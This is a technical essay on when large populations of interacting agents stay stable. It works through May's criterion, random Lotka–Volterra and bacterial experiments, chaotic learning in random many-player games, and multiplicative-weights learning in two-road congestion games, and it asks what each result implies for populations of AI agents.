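May gave every species the same fixed damping. In a real system, the force that brings an agent back to its usual behaviour may itself come from the others. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, studied competitors of size x that change according to a rule of the form

dx_i/dt = x_i^p − x_i^q · Σ A_ij x_j.

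The first term is competitor i's own growth, and the second is its loss to competition. The positive numbers A_ij set how strongly each competitor j affects i. The exponents p and q determine how fast the two terms rise with i's own size. If p is larger than q, a stable system has an upper limit on the number of competitors, as May found. If p is smaller than q, it has a lower limit instead, and adding competitors makes stability more likely. The standard ecological model has p = q, which Mazzarisi and Smerlak regard as a special case in which two effects cancel.

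In their example with p = 1 and q = 1.5, a competitor that grows beyond its usual size shrinks back because its losses rise faster than its growth. Linearising the equation gives a damping of about 0.5 from this source, whatever the number of competitors. Each new competitor also makes all the others smaller, and smaller competitors affect one another less. If we ignore differences in size, each competitor's effect on another falls in proportion to 1/n. This is the same favourable scaling as before, but here it comes from the dynamics instead of from limited attention.

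Simulations with up to 100 competitors and random interaction strengths agreed with the theory, provided the exponents did not differ much between competitors. Biology offers some support for p below 1, since the growth of organisms scales with roughly the three-quarter power of their mass. However, Mazzarisi and Smerlak also identify a broad class of models that diversity always destabilises, in which the growth rate per head depends on a weighted sum of all the sizes. AI agents competing for customers or computing time could behave either way, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect stability.

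### Past the limit

The random Lotka–Volterra model is the standard tool for studying what happens after stability is lost. The abundance x_i of each species follows

dx_i/dt = x_i · (1 − x_i − Σ a_ij x_j),

with random numbers a_ij for the effects of the other species. A species' abundance can fall to zero but never below it, so the model allows extinctions, which May's does not. For AI agents, the counterpart of an extinction would be a seller that leaves the market or a strategy that nobody uses any more.

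Species start to go extinct well before the stability limit. *Dynamically evolved community size and stability of random Lotka-Volterra ecosystems (2018)* shows that some of the original species die out before the system reaches a stable fixed point. May's criterion then applies only to the survivors. According to Louis-Sarrola and Ros (2026), in *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, stability breaks down when σ√n reaches √2/(1 + τ), at which point exactly half of the species remain. The starting pool can therefore be twice as large as May's formula allows. With the running example's values and a little competition on average, 500 species could settle into a stable community of 250.

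*Route to Chaos and Unified Dynamical Framework of Multi-Species Ecosystems* (Delabays, 2025) reports simulations of what happens beyond this point. In some, further extinctions bring the system to a new fixed point with fewer species. In others, the system enters a limit cycle or becomes chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Cycles and chaos preserved more species, because the community could persist without losing any. *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka-Volterra systems* (2024) describes another outcome, in which abundances grow without bound because the species help one another too much on average. This resembles the case of the outlier eigenvalue.

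Reciprocity again helps determine which of these outcomes occurs. Louis-Sarrola and Ros divide the region past the limit into two phases. In the "fragile" phase, every state that is stable for the species present can be invaded by some absent species. In the "robust" phase, exponentially many stable states also resist invasion. The boundary lies at a reciprocity of about 0.87 when σ√n is 1, and about 0.71 when it is 2. These values are close to those of Ben Arous and colleagues, although the models are quite different. If reciprocity is low, a market that has stabilized because some sellers left may become unstable again when one of them returns.

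### A laboratory test with bacteria

In a 2022 *Science* study, Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues tested this picture on bacterial communities. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes how they grew between 2 and 48 species together and strengthened the interactions by adding food. More food means larger populations, which change their surroundings more, for instance by making them more acidic.

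The communities went through three phases as the number of species or the strength of their interactions increased. At first all the species coexisted stably. Then some died out, but the rest coexisted stably. Finally the populations fluctuated persistently, and a larger share of species tended to survive than in stable communities, which fits the simulations by Delabays. The order of the phases agreed with the theory, and the researchers could map them using only the number of species and the strength of their interactions, without knowing which species harmed which.

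A later experiment by the same group shows more clearly how much species number and interaction strength predict. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, assembled 17 communities of 20 species each from a library of 80 bacterial strains and added plenty of glucose and urea. Eight communities fluctuated and nine settled. No community fluctuated when nutrients were low. The two quantities therefore predicted when fluctuations were possible, but they were little help in predicting which communities in the same conditions would fluctuate. Invading species established themselves more often in fluctuating communities (8 of 61 attempts) than in stable ones (1 of 60).

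The experiments have some limits as a test of May's criterion. Interactions were mainly competitive, so the experiments could not show whether the type of interaction affects stability, as Allesina and Tang's results imply it should. In the model that Hu and colleagues compare with their data, the average interaction (μ) and its spread (σ) rise together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Hu and colleagues describe the fluctuations as either chaos or limit cycles, and twelve daily growth cycles are too few to tell which.

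*Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* describes about 100 bacterial communities that researchers started from different mixtures of the same species. With more species and stronger interactions, the same community could end in several states, as the theory predicts. But communities also divided into an acidic group with little biomass and an alkaline group with much more, and some could end up in either group. That division came from the chemistry of the medium, and no one could have predicted it from the number of species and the strength of their interactions.

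### A comparable test with agents

A similar experiment with AI agents would need to draw many populations of each size from a library of agents that differ in their models, instructions or tools. It would also need a way to adjust interaction strength without changing the task, such as varying the share of an agent's payoff that depends on the others. To distinguish May's explanation from an effect of population size alone, researchers would have to increase n once with connectance fixed and once with the number of neighbours fixed. His formula predicts a loss of stability only in the first case.

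Experimenters would also have to measure the interactions, because a control setting is not a value of σ. One way is to shift one agent's action by a known amount and compare the other agents' actions with those in undisturbed runs. The average response of connected agents gives μ. The spread gives σ, but only after subtracting the variation between identical runs, because otherwise randomness in the agents' outputs would be mistaken for strong interaction. Repeating this as the population grows would show directly whether links weaken with size.

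Researchers should make the prediction from these measurements before observing the long-run behaviour. They would then need to run each population from several starting states, to detect multiple outcomes, and for long enough to distinguish slow settling from lasting fluctuation. The bacterial results suggest that each setting needs many populations. With 17, an observed share of about one half has a standard error of 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to locate a boundary roughly but not to show how sharp it is.

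## Learning in random games with many players

May's criterion takes the agents' effects on one another as given. In a game, those effects follow from the payoffs and from how the players learn, so theorists can work out when a population of learners should settle down. Their answer is much like May's square root and comes mainly from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, the 2018 paper by James Sanders, Doyne Farmer and Tobias Galla that Hammond and colleagues cite in their warning about chaos.

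### Chaos with only two players

Learning can be chaotic even in a simple game with two players. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied a version of rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, but a tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other, so the game is still zero-sum. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the broadcaster whose programmes people think are better has the advantage. Each player raises the probability of an action in proportion to how much better than average that action is doing, and never forgets past results.

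With ε = 0, the probabilities moved in regular orbits and never approached the equilibrium. With ε = 0.25, some starting points still led to regular orbits but others led to chaos, and with ε = 0.5 more of them led to chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent reported is about 0.06 per unit of time, so a small error takes about 37 units to grow tenfold. Regular and chaotic orbits lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. In the long run, every orbit gives the players the same average payoff as the equilibrium, though with larger swings along the way.

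Sato and colleagues argue that capable players should be more prone to chaos than to regular cycles. An opponent who can extrapolate will exploit any regular pattern in a player's behaviour, so the pattern won't last. Chaotic behaviour gives the opponent much less to exploit.

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 actions for each player. The players' strategies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot the past quickly. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, the strategies usually kept changing, either in limit cycles or chaotically. In the most complicated run they show, the probability of an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise sharply again.

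A careful player could predict an opponent whose play follows a limit cycle by looking for similar stretches in past play. The same method works if the chaos has only a few dimensions, but with many dimensions the record is never long enough to search for close matches. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore unlearnable by any method. They tested only one learning method, and in the abstract of the journal version (2013) they limited their conclusion to "at least for some learning algorithms".

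### The learning rule

Galla and Farmer used a rule called experience-weighted attraction, as did Sanders and colleagues. Camerer and Ho introduced it to describe how people learn in laboratory games, where it fits reasonably well. In the simplified form that both papers use, each player keeps a score Q_i for every action i and updates all the scores after each round:

Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)·Q_i(t) + (expected payoff of action i in round t)

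The memory loss α is the fraction of the old score that the player discards. With α = 0 the player remembers every round equally, and with α = 1 only the latest round counts. Every action gets credit for what it would have earned against the opponents' current mixed strategies, even if the player didn't choose it. The rule therefore assumes that players know the payoffs, and it leaves no room for luck. (Galla and Farmer also tried a version with luck, and the differences were not dramatic.)

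The player then turns the scores into probabilities:

x_i = e^(βQ_i) / Σ_j e^(βQ_j)

The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very large β the player almost always picks the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a player has two actions and one always earns 1 more than the other. The gap between their scores grows until it reaches 1/α, where forgetting removes as much each round as the new payoff adds. The odds of picking the better action are then e^(β/α) to 1. If α/β = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, so the player picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. If α/β = 0.1, they are about 22,000 to 1. The ratio α/β alone determines where players settle, if they settle. When α and β are both small, so that learning is gradual, it also determines whether they settle.

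The ratio α/β plays the same role here as damping does in May's model. Payoffs push players towards some actions and away from others, while forgetting pulls them back towards choosing at random.

### Random payoffs and three kinds of outcome

With n players and k actions each, there are kⁿ combinations of actions. For every combination, Sanders and colleagues draw each player's payoff from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then leave the payoffs fixed while the players learn. As with May's matrices, the randomness represents an observer's ignorance of the details. A game with ten players and ten actions each requires 100 billion random numbers, so these simulations can't get very large.

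The competition parameter Γ sets the correlation between any two players' payoffs, which is Γ/(n − 1) for each combination of actions. At Γ = −1 all the payoffs sum to zero, at Γ = 0 they are uncorrelated, and at Γ = n − 1 everyone receives the same payoff.

When α/β is large, the players reach the same fixed point whatever strategies they start with. When it is small and Γ is positive, there are usually many stable fixed points, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach. If Γ is negative instead, the strategies usually keep changing chaotically. Limit cycles are common near the edge of the stable region, especially around Γ = 0.

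One set of runs had three players with 20 actions each and Γ = −0.5. The strategies settled quickly when α/β was 2, went into a limit cycle at 0.76 and became chaotic at 0.74. At 0.2, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰. Other runs, with weakly positive Γ and long memories, looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

The pattern resembles the one that Ben Arous and colleagues found beyond May's limit, with Γ in the role of reciprocity.

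### Where the stability boundary comes from

Nobody can solve a game with billions of payoffs directly, but averaging over all random games makes the problem much smaller. When each player has many actions, each action's expected payoff is a sum of many small random terms, so it follows a normal distribution. All actions are also statistically alike. Sanders and colleagues can therefore replace the whole game with one representative action that receives a random payoff.

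The spread of that payoff depends on how unevenly the opponents divide their choices among their actions. Because the opponents are also learning, their unevenness depends in turn on random payoffs with the same spread. The fixed point must satisfy both relations, which gives an equation for it. The last step is to disturb the fixed point slightly and calculate whether the disturbance grows or shrinks as all the players learn.

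For Γ = 0, the calculation can be done by hand. Let x be k times the probability of an action, so that x averages 1, and let q be the average of x². q is 1 when players choose uniformly at random and rises as they concentrate on fewer actions. Sanders and colleagues choose the units of β so that the expected payoffs of a player's actions have a variance of 1 when all the opponents choose uniformly at random. Each opponent's uneven choices multiply that variance by q, so with n − 1 opponents it becomes q^(n−1).

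At the fixed point, forgetting balances learning, and the logarithm of x equals β/α times the payoff, plus a constant. This logarithm is therefore normally distributed, with variance (β/α)²q^(n−1). A quantity of this kind with an average of 1 has an average square of e raised to that variance, so

q = exp[(β/α)²·q^(n−1)].

Now let all the players' strategies shift by small random amounts. Any of a player's n − 1 opponents can pass on the disturbance, so the variance of the resulting shift in payoffs is (n − 1)q^(n−2) times the variance of the original shift. The player turns a shift in payoff into a shift in x by multiplying it by (β/α)x, and the average square of that factor is (β/α)²q. After one pass through the population, the variance of the disturbance has changed by the product of the two factors. It doesn't grow if

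(n − 1)(β/α)²·q^(n−1) ≤ 1.

At the boundary the left side equals 1, so (β/α)²q^(n−1) is 1/(n − 1). Putting this into the fixed-point equation gives q = e^(1/(n−1)), and hence q^(n−1) = e. The boundary condition then becomes (n − 1)(β/α)²e = 1, so learning is stable only if

α/β > √(e(n − 1)).

| Players | Smallest stable α/β | Typical deviation from random choice at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 131% |
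| 5 | 3.30 | 53% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 34% |
| 101 | 16.5 | 10% |

The last column, calculated from q, gives the standard deviation of an action's probability as a percentage of its probability under random choice. With 101 players, an action that random choice would pick 2 per cent of the time typically has a probability between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. Players in so large a game can settle only if they learn almost nothing. The fixed point is a Nash equilibrium only in the limit where players forget nothing, so failing to settle there doesn't necessarily mean they play worse.

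### The likeness to May's square root

Squaring May's criterion gives nC(σ/d)² < 1. In the learning model, C = 1 because every player affects every other, and n − 1 replaces n because players don't affect themselves. The ratio β/α replaces σ/d. The only other difference is the factor e, which arises because players who concentrate on a few actions make one another's payoffs more variable. Because independent effects partly cancel, May's threshold grows as the square root of n and the learning threshold as the square root of n − 1. Going from 2 players to 101 therefore raises the required α/β tenfold.

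The match is closer still in a game with only two actions per player, which Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud introduced and named after a physical model of disordered magnets. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, derive it from explicit payoffs. Each player chooses one action per round and plays it against every other player in a separate two-player game. Let m_i be the probability of player i's first action minus that of the second, so that m_i = 0 means choosing at random. If no player has a built-in preference, their equation for gradual learning becomes, close to m = 0,

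dm_i/dt = −2(α/β)·m_i + Σ_j A_ij·m_j,

where A_ij is the advantage that player i's first action has over the second when player j plays the first. This is May's model with a damping of 2α/β. If s is the standard deviation of the numbers A_ij and Γ is the correlation between A_ij and A_ji, Allesina and Tang's criterion says that the point is stable when

s√(n − 1)·(1 + Γ) < 2α/β.

Chan and Galla reach the same boundary by averaging over random games, with payoffs scaled so that s√(n − 1) stays fixed as n grows. In one example with 100 players, Γ = −0.5 and s√(n − 1) = 1, the boundary is at α/β = 0.25. All the players ended up choosing at random when α/β was 0.3, but their strategies fluctuated without settling when it was 0.1.

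The two models give different results for zero-sum games. In the pairwise game, learning at Γ = −1 is stable for any number of players, as long as they forget at all. In the game of Sanders and colleagues, this holds only for two players. With more, learning is unstable over a range of small α/β even when the payoffs sum to zero, and for large n the stability boundary is almost the same for every Γ between −1 and 0. This is probably because rivalry stabilizes learning much less when it is spread across all the players than when it runs between pairs. If 101 players' payoffs sum to zero, the correlation between any two of them is only −0.01, so any two players are barely opponents.

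Even in the pairwise game, rivalry gives this protection only if learning is gradual. If players remember only the last round (α = 1), the boundary near random choice depends on 1 + |Γ| instead of 1 + Γ, which triples the required α/β from 0.25 to 0.75 in the example with Γ = −0.5. In May's model, agents that take turns lose the benefit of exploitative pairs for the same reason.

Chan and Galla also gave players random preferences for one of their two actions, which enlarged the stable region. A player who nearly always picks the same action hardly responds to the others, so although settled players in this version don't choose at random, they adapt little.

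### How well simulations match the theory

Sanders and colleagues simulated games with 2, 3, 4 and 5 players, with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions per player respectively. These were about the largest games they could compute. For each setting of α and Γ, they ran the learning rule from 500 random starting conditions for up to 500,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if every probability varied by less than 1 per cent over a batch of 10,000 steps, as a limit cycle if the strategies kept returning to within 0.1 per cent of an earlier state, and as chaos otherwise.

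The unstable region extended to larger values of α as the number of players rose, as the formula predicts. (One figure caption in the paper has the boundary moving the other way, but the text, formula and simulations contradict it.) With two players and 50 actions, the predicted boundary was quite accurate. With five players and four actions, it was consistently too high, so some populations settled where the theory predicts instability. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to the small number of actions, because the theory assumes infinitely many. In the preprint, the fit for two players does improve as the number of actions increases.

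These runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the square-root relationship, because five players are very few and the number of actions fell every time the number of players rose. Chan and Galla's simulations are a better test of a large population, since they used 100 players, with 20 games and 40 starting points for each setting. Learning nearly always reached a single fixed point on the side of the boundary where the theory predicts it would. But all of these tests used 100 players, so the simulations didn't measure how the boundary moves as a population grows.

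The evidence for chaos itself is less complete, because the rules above would also count a run that was slow to settle as chaotic. Sanders and colleagues calculated Lyapunov exponents and say they are confident that most of the unsettled behaviour was chaos, but they had numerical problems and chose not to present the results. Galla and Farmer reported the dimensions of their chaotic attractors for two players.

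In the chaotic runs, the players' total payoff alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets. Both groups suggest that this clustering may be common wherever people learn to play complicated games. But as changes get larger, they become rare much faster in the model than in real markets.

### Is chaos the norm?

Sanders and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that chaotic behaviour "may be the norm" for complicated games with many players, and in the published abstract that it is the norm. They argue that the unstable region grows in proportion to √n and eventually covers the whole range of parameters.

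Instability becomes dominant as players join only if α/β stays the same. For any number of players, learning is stable at every value of α/β above the boundary. Learners with α/β = 5, for example, are stable in groups of up to ten. Learners can remain stable in groups of any size if they forget faster or respond less sharply to payoffs as the group grows, so that α/β rises in proportion to √n, but their choices then become closer and closer to random.

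Real learners may be unstable even with only two players. From pooled laboratory data on people, Galla and Farmer estimate α/β at about 0.03, far below the stability boundary of 1.65 for two players with unrelated payoffs. If this estimate is right, learning would already be unstable with two players, so adding more would not be the cause of the instability. Galla and Farmer warn that the estimate varies considerably between games and comes from games with few actions. It also depends on the units of payoff, and it is unclear what α and β would mean for an agent built on a language model.

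The units of β cause a more serious difficulty. Holding α/β fixed sounds like keeping the same learners and adding more of them, but Sanders and colleagues first multiply the scale of β by √(k^(n−1)). In the original units, the boundary is

α/β = √(e(n − 1)/k^(n−1)),

which falls as players join. With ten actions each, it is 0.52 for two players and 0.033 for five. Learners with an unscaled ratio of 0.1 would thus be unstable in pairs and stable in groups of five, the reverse of the headline result.

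This happens because the influences of many randomising opponents average out. Every action then has nearly the same expected payoff, and a learner with fixed sensitivity can barely tell the actions apart. Sanders and colleagues rescale β because learning would otherwise become trivial in large games. This rescaling is reasonable for learners who judge each payoff against the typical spread of payoffs, such as those who care only about which option ranks first, but it is wrong for learners who respond to the absolute size of payoffs.

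If payoffs add up over pairs, as in Chan and Galla's game, this averaging doesn't occur. The boundary then rises as √(n − 1), provided that each new opponent brings stakes as large as those of the earlier ones. If a player's total stakes stay the same and are spread over more opponents, s falls in proportion to 1/√n and the boundary doesn't move. As in May's model, a growing population is therefore linked to instability only if each agent's total exposure to the others grows as they join.

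Even where the boundary rises, games beyond it can have many fixed points rather than chaos. Sanders and colleagues could calculate the boundary only for Γ up to zero. In their simulations with positive Γ, chaos was rare and more players meant more fixed points. Chan and Galla's formula also covers positive Γ, where they too found mostly multiple fixed points. A population with partly shared goals is more likely to get stuck in one of many arrangements than to fluctuate forever.

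Tests of other learning rules give mixed support. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) tested six well-known rules on randomly generated games and found that best-reply cycles predict when all six fail to converge. In such a cycle, each player in turn switches to the best answer to what the others are doing, and the sequence eventually returns to its start, as in Matching Pennies. These cycles dominate in complicated, competitive games. Experience-weighted attraction is therefore not the only learning rule that fails to converge.

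However, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that simple adaptive rules can do much better in games with a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. In almost all such games with enough players relative to actions, a path of best responses leads from every non-equilibrium combination of actions to every pure equilibrium. So if one randomly chosen player at a time switches to its best response, play eventually leaves any cycle and reaches an equilibrium, where it stays.

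Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) extended this to games with many actions in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*. They found that, for a given number of players, a fixed share of games lack such paths, but this share is small with three or more players and shrinks rapidly as more join. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Milionis and colleagues, since it allows for a few games in which the rule fails.

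How reassuring this is depends on how many games have a pure equilibrium and how long players take to find it. With unrelated payoffs, each of the kⁿ combinations of actions is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ, so a game has one on average. In large games the number of pure equilibria roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about 37 per cent of games have none. In the rest, play is guaranteed only to reach one eventually, and a search through kⁿ combinations could take far longer than any real interaction lasts.

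Random payoffs are also a poor model of most real games. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) applied experience-weighted attraction to every kind of game with two players and two actions. When the players adapted quickly, games with a cycle of best responses commonly produced limit cycles or chaos. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games where eliminating inferior actions leaves one outcome, the players converged. In games that reward coordination, they settled on one of several equilibria.

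A randomly drawn game with many actions and opposed interests nearly always contains best-reply cycles, whereas the rules of a market or a road network may prevent or create them. Real agents also seldom interact with the whole population at once or all share the same α and β, as the players in these models do.

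## How crowding turns steady learning into chaos

Random games can't show whether instability comes from the number of players or from their conflicting payoffs. Congestion games separate these two causes. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, that become slower as more players use them. Many learning rules reach equilibrium in these games, so game theorists have long considered them well behaved. But Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The route to chaos in routing games* that one standard learning rule becomes unstable with only two roads once there is enough traffic.

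### Two roads and one learning rule

Suppose that n delivery agents each send a van every day by one of two roads. A trip on road 1 takes 0.3 minutes times the number of vans on that road, and a trip on road 2 takes 0.7 minutes times the number of vans there. The two times are equal when 70 per cent of the vans take road 1. This split is the Nash equilibrium, and it also gives the lowest total travel time. With 100 agents, every trip then takes 21 minutes.

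Let x be the share of vans on road 1 and b its equilibrium value, here 0.7. The trip on road 1 takes (1 − b)nx minutes and the trip on road 2 takes bn(1 − x), so road 1 is slower by n(x − b) minutes.

The agents learn by multiplicative weights update. Each day, an agent multiplies its probability of choosing each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, then rescales the two results so that they sum to 1. The number ε is the learning rate. This is the experience-weighted attraction of the previous section without any forgetting. If all agents use the same probabilities, the share of vans on road 1 changes from x to

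x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b))), where a = n·ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The odds of taking road 1, x/(1 − x), are multiplied by e^(−a(x − b)). When ε is about 0.049, each minute that a road is slower than the other cuts the odds of choosing it by about 5 per cent, and each added agent raises a by 0.05.

To find when the equilibrium is stable, let x differ from b by a small amount δ. The logarithm of the odds then differs from its equilibrium value by δ/(b(1 − b)), and the update subtracts aδ from it. Multiplying by b(1 − b) converts the result back into a share, so the next day's deviation is

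(1 − ab(1 − b))·δ.

The factor in front of δ is the slope of the map at the equilibrium. The deviation shrinks only if the slope lies between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium is stable when

a < 2/(b(1 − b)).

For b = 0.7, the limit is 2/0.21, or about 9.5. If each agent adds 0.05, the population becomes unstable at about 190 agents. Iterating the map gives the following results.

| Agents | a | Slope | Share of vans on road 1 in the long run |
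|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.48 | Settles at 70% without overshooting |
| 100 | 5 | −0.05 | Settles at 70% almost at once |
| 150 | 7.5 | −0.58 | Overshoots, then settles at 70% |
| 220 | 11 | −1.31 | Alternates between about 90% and 50% |
| 270 | 13.5 | −1.84 | Repeats 98%, 53%, 92%, 37% |
| 400 | 20 | −3.2 | Does not settle at 70%; chaotic paths exist |

### Why the agents miss a good equilibrium

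Suppose 80 per cent of the vans are on road 1. With 100 agents, road 1 takes 24 minutes and road 2 takes 14. The ten-minute gap lowers the share on road 1 to 71 per cent the next day, and the two roads then take nearly the same time. With 300 agents, the same shares give 72 and 42 minutes. The gap is now 30 minutes, and the share on road 1 drops to 47 per cent. Road 2 then takes 111 minutes and road 1 only 42, so the following day 96 per cent of the vans are on road 1. Each agent reacts to a minute's delay as before, but the same percentage imbalance now produces a time gap three times as large, and all the agents react to it at once.

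In the simplest case, two agents start on the same road, both switch to the other, and keep switching together forever. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that multiplicative weights can produce this two-step cycle on identical roads and chaos on unequal ones. But its two-agent examples need extremely aggressive learning. The cycle example uses ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, so a cost difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. Chotibut and colleagues showed that a large population can get the same result with a small ε, because only the combination a matters.

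The chaos comes from how the agents update, not from the game itself. Every congestion game has a potential function, whose value falls whenever a single agent switches to a resource that is better for it. With two roads, the function's graph is a smooth valley with the equilibrium at the bottom. Agents move steadily downhill if they switch one at a time or adjust continuously. If they all move in the same step, they can jump across the valley and land higher on the other side. Adding agents makes the valley steeper, so a learning rate that was once safe becomes too large. May's model overshoots in the same way when the mean interaction is negative and agents act in discrete steps.

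The model treats traffic as a fluid. Chotibut and colleagues also show that if n separate agents all start with the same probabilities and learn each road's expected travel time, they follow the same map, with n − 1 in place of n in the formula for a. These conditions keep the agents perfectly synchronised, which favours overshooting.

### From a two-day cycle to chaos

Just above the limit, the share alternates between a high and a low value. As a rises further, this two-step cycle becomes unstable and a four-step cycle replaces it, then one of eight steps, and so on. Dynamicists call this sequence period doubling. The doublings come closer and closer together until the share becomes chaotic.

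Whether the sequence reaches chaos depends on whether the roads are identical. If they are, so that b = 0.5, almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle once a exceeds 8, however large the population. With unequal roads, chaos always appears once a is large enough.

The proof of chaos relies on the existence of a three-step cycle. By a known theorem, one exists if some starting share falls on the first step but is above its starting value after three steps, or the reverse. With 400 agents and b = 0.7, a share of 95 per cent falls to 11, rises to almost 100 and then drops to 97.5, which is above where it started. Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem then guarantees cycles of every length, as well as an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

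Li–Yorke chaos is a weaker guarantee than a positive Lyapunov exponent in a typical run. A stable cycle can still attract nearly every starting point, because the chaotic starting points may be too rare to hit by chance. Chotibut and colleagues therefore also calculated Lyapunov exponents numerically and found chaotic regions with bands of stable cycles between them. For some values of a and b, there are two stable cycles, and the starting share determines which one the population reaches.

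The proof extends to travel times that rise as a power of traffic and to any number of roads. With three or more roads, chaos appears in large populations even if the roads are identical. The proof for three or more roads covers only a special set of starting points, so it doesn't establish what a typical population will do.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the two-road result to a wide family of learning rules. Each rule chooses the probabilities that minimize the sum of the travel time they would have produced so far and a penalty that discourages abrupt changes. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, for which a locally stable equilibrium attracts every starting point at which both roads have some traffic. With a different penalty and b = 0.61, the equilibrium is locally stable until a reaches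 about 3.28, but Bielawski and colleagues found chaos at a = 3.25.

### Averages that look like equilibrium

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share on road 1 converges exactly to b, whether the daily shares settle, cycle or behave chaotically. Someone who saw only long-run averages would therefore conclude in every case that the agents had found the equilibrium. The average converges because each day's update subtracts a(x − b) from the logarithm of the odds, and that logarithm always stays within fixed bounds. The deviations can't keep adding up in one direction, so their average must go to zero.

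The two roads also take equally long on average, so the agents never learn to prefer one. But the fluctuations are expensive, because on any given day more vans are on the crowded road. Relative to the best possible total travel time, the average total is

1 + (variance of x)/(b(1 − b)).

With 220 agents, the share on road 1 alternates between about 90 and 50 per cent, a variance of about 0.04. The average trip takes about 55 minutes, 19 per cent longer than the 46 minutes at equilibrium. An agent that always took the same road would average 46 minutes on either one. The other agents lengthen their own trips by reacting to the previous day's traffic.

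On identical roads, with 200 agents and the same learning rate, the share of agents on one road swings between roughly 15 and 85 per cent, and total travel time is about 50 per cent above its minimum. In much larger populations, almost all agents take the same road on any given day, and total travel time approaches its worst possible value, twice the minimum.

### The learning rate must not shrink

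The population effect rests on one condition: the learning rate must not fall as total demand rises. In the formula for a, the factor n is there because travel times grow with the number of vans while ε stays the same. If the agents instead divide every travel time by n before learning from it, the difference between the roads becomes x − b, and

a = ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The value of a no longer depends on the number of agents. With the same ε, it is 0.05 for both 50 and 50,000 agents, and the equilibrium is stable in both cases. At b = 0.7, the equilibrium would lose stability only if ε exceeded 0.9999. For small ε, dividing the times by n has the same effect as reducing the learning rate in proportion to 1/n. May's limit similarly disappears when links weaken as the population grows.

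Another result by Palaiopanos and colleagues contains the same condition, that larger populations have to learn more slowly. They proved that a nearly identical rule, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, converges in every congestion game with any number of agents, provided each game's equilibria are isolated points. But the rule only makes sense if ε × cost stays below 1 for every possible cost. In the two-road example, a trip could take up to 0.7n minutes, so an ε of about 0.05 is allowed only for fewer than about 30 agents.

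Chotibut and colleagues object that normalising costs "only masks" the problem of slow convergence. Theorists usually choose units in which the worst possible cost is 1. In a large city, that unit is the time needed to clear a traffic jam containing every car, so a small error in that unit could mean an enormous delay. This is a fair criticism of guarantees about cost, but it doesn't restore the instability. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, a small imbalance shrinks by about 1 per cent a day and halves in about 66 days, whatever the number of agents, although more agents mean longer delays on each of those days.

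They also point to simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant of it failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than a simple greedy rule. The same group later attributed the variant's poor performance to slow stabilisation, which is a different failure from overshooting.

A learning rate that falls over time may not help soon enough. Suppose ε is 1/√t on day t, a common choice, and travel times are in minutes as before. With 1,000 agents and b = 0.7, a stays above the limit for about 11,000 days, or 30 years. If the population also grows in proportion to √t, a may never fall below the limit.

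Whether real agents keep ε fixed is an empirical question. Bielawski and colleagues argue that people react more strongly as delays mount, and they cite laboratory studies in which people learned faster than the usual guarantees allow. Those studies support high learning rates, but the population effect depends more specifically on agents responding to an extra minute just as strongly when everyone's trips are long as when they are short. An agent that compares the roads by percentage difference would respond less strongly when trips are long.

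### What forgetting changes

In the random games of the previous section, forgetting the past made learning more stable. On two roads its effect is mixed. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added memory loss α to the learning rule. The fixed point x* then lies between b and an even split, and the slope there is

1 − α − a·x*(1 − x*).

Forgetting and the response to travel times both pull a deviation back, so when agents are already overshooting, forgetting makes the overshoot larger. For identical roads, the stability limit on a falls from 8 with full memory to 4 when agents remember only the last day. For b = 0.7, forgetting at α = 0.6 lowers the limit from 9.5 to about 6.1, so the population becomes unstable at about 122 agents instead of 190.

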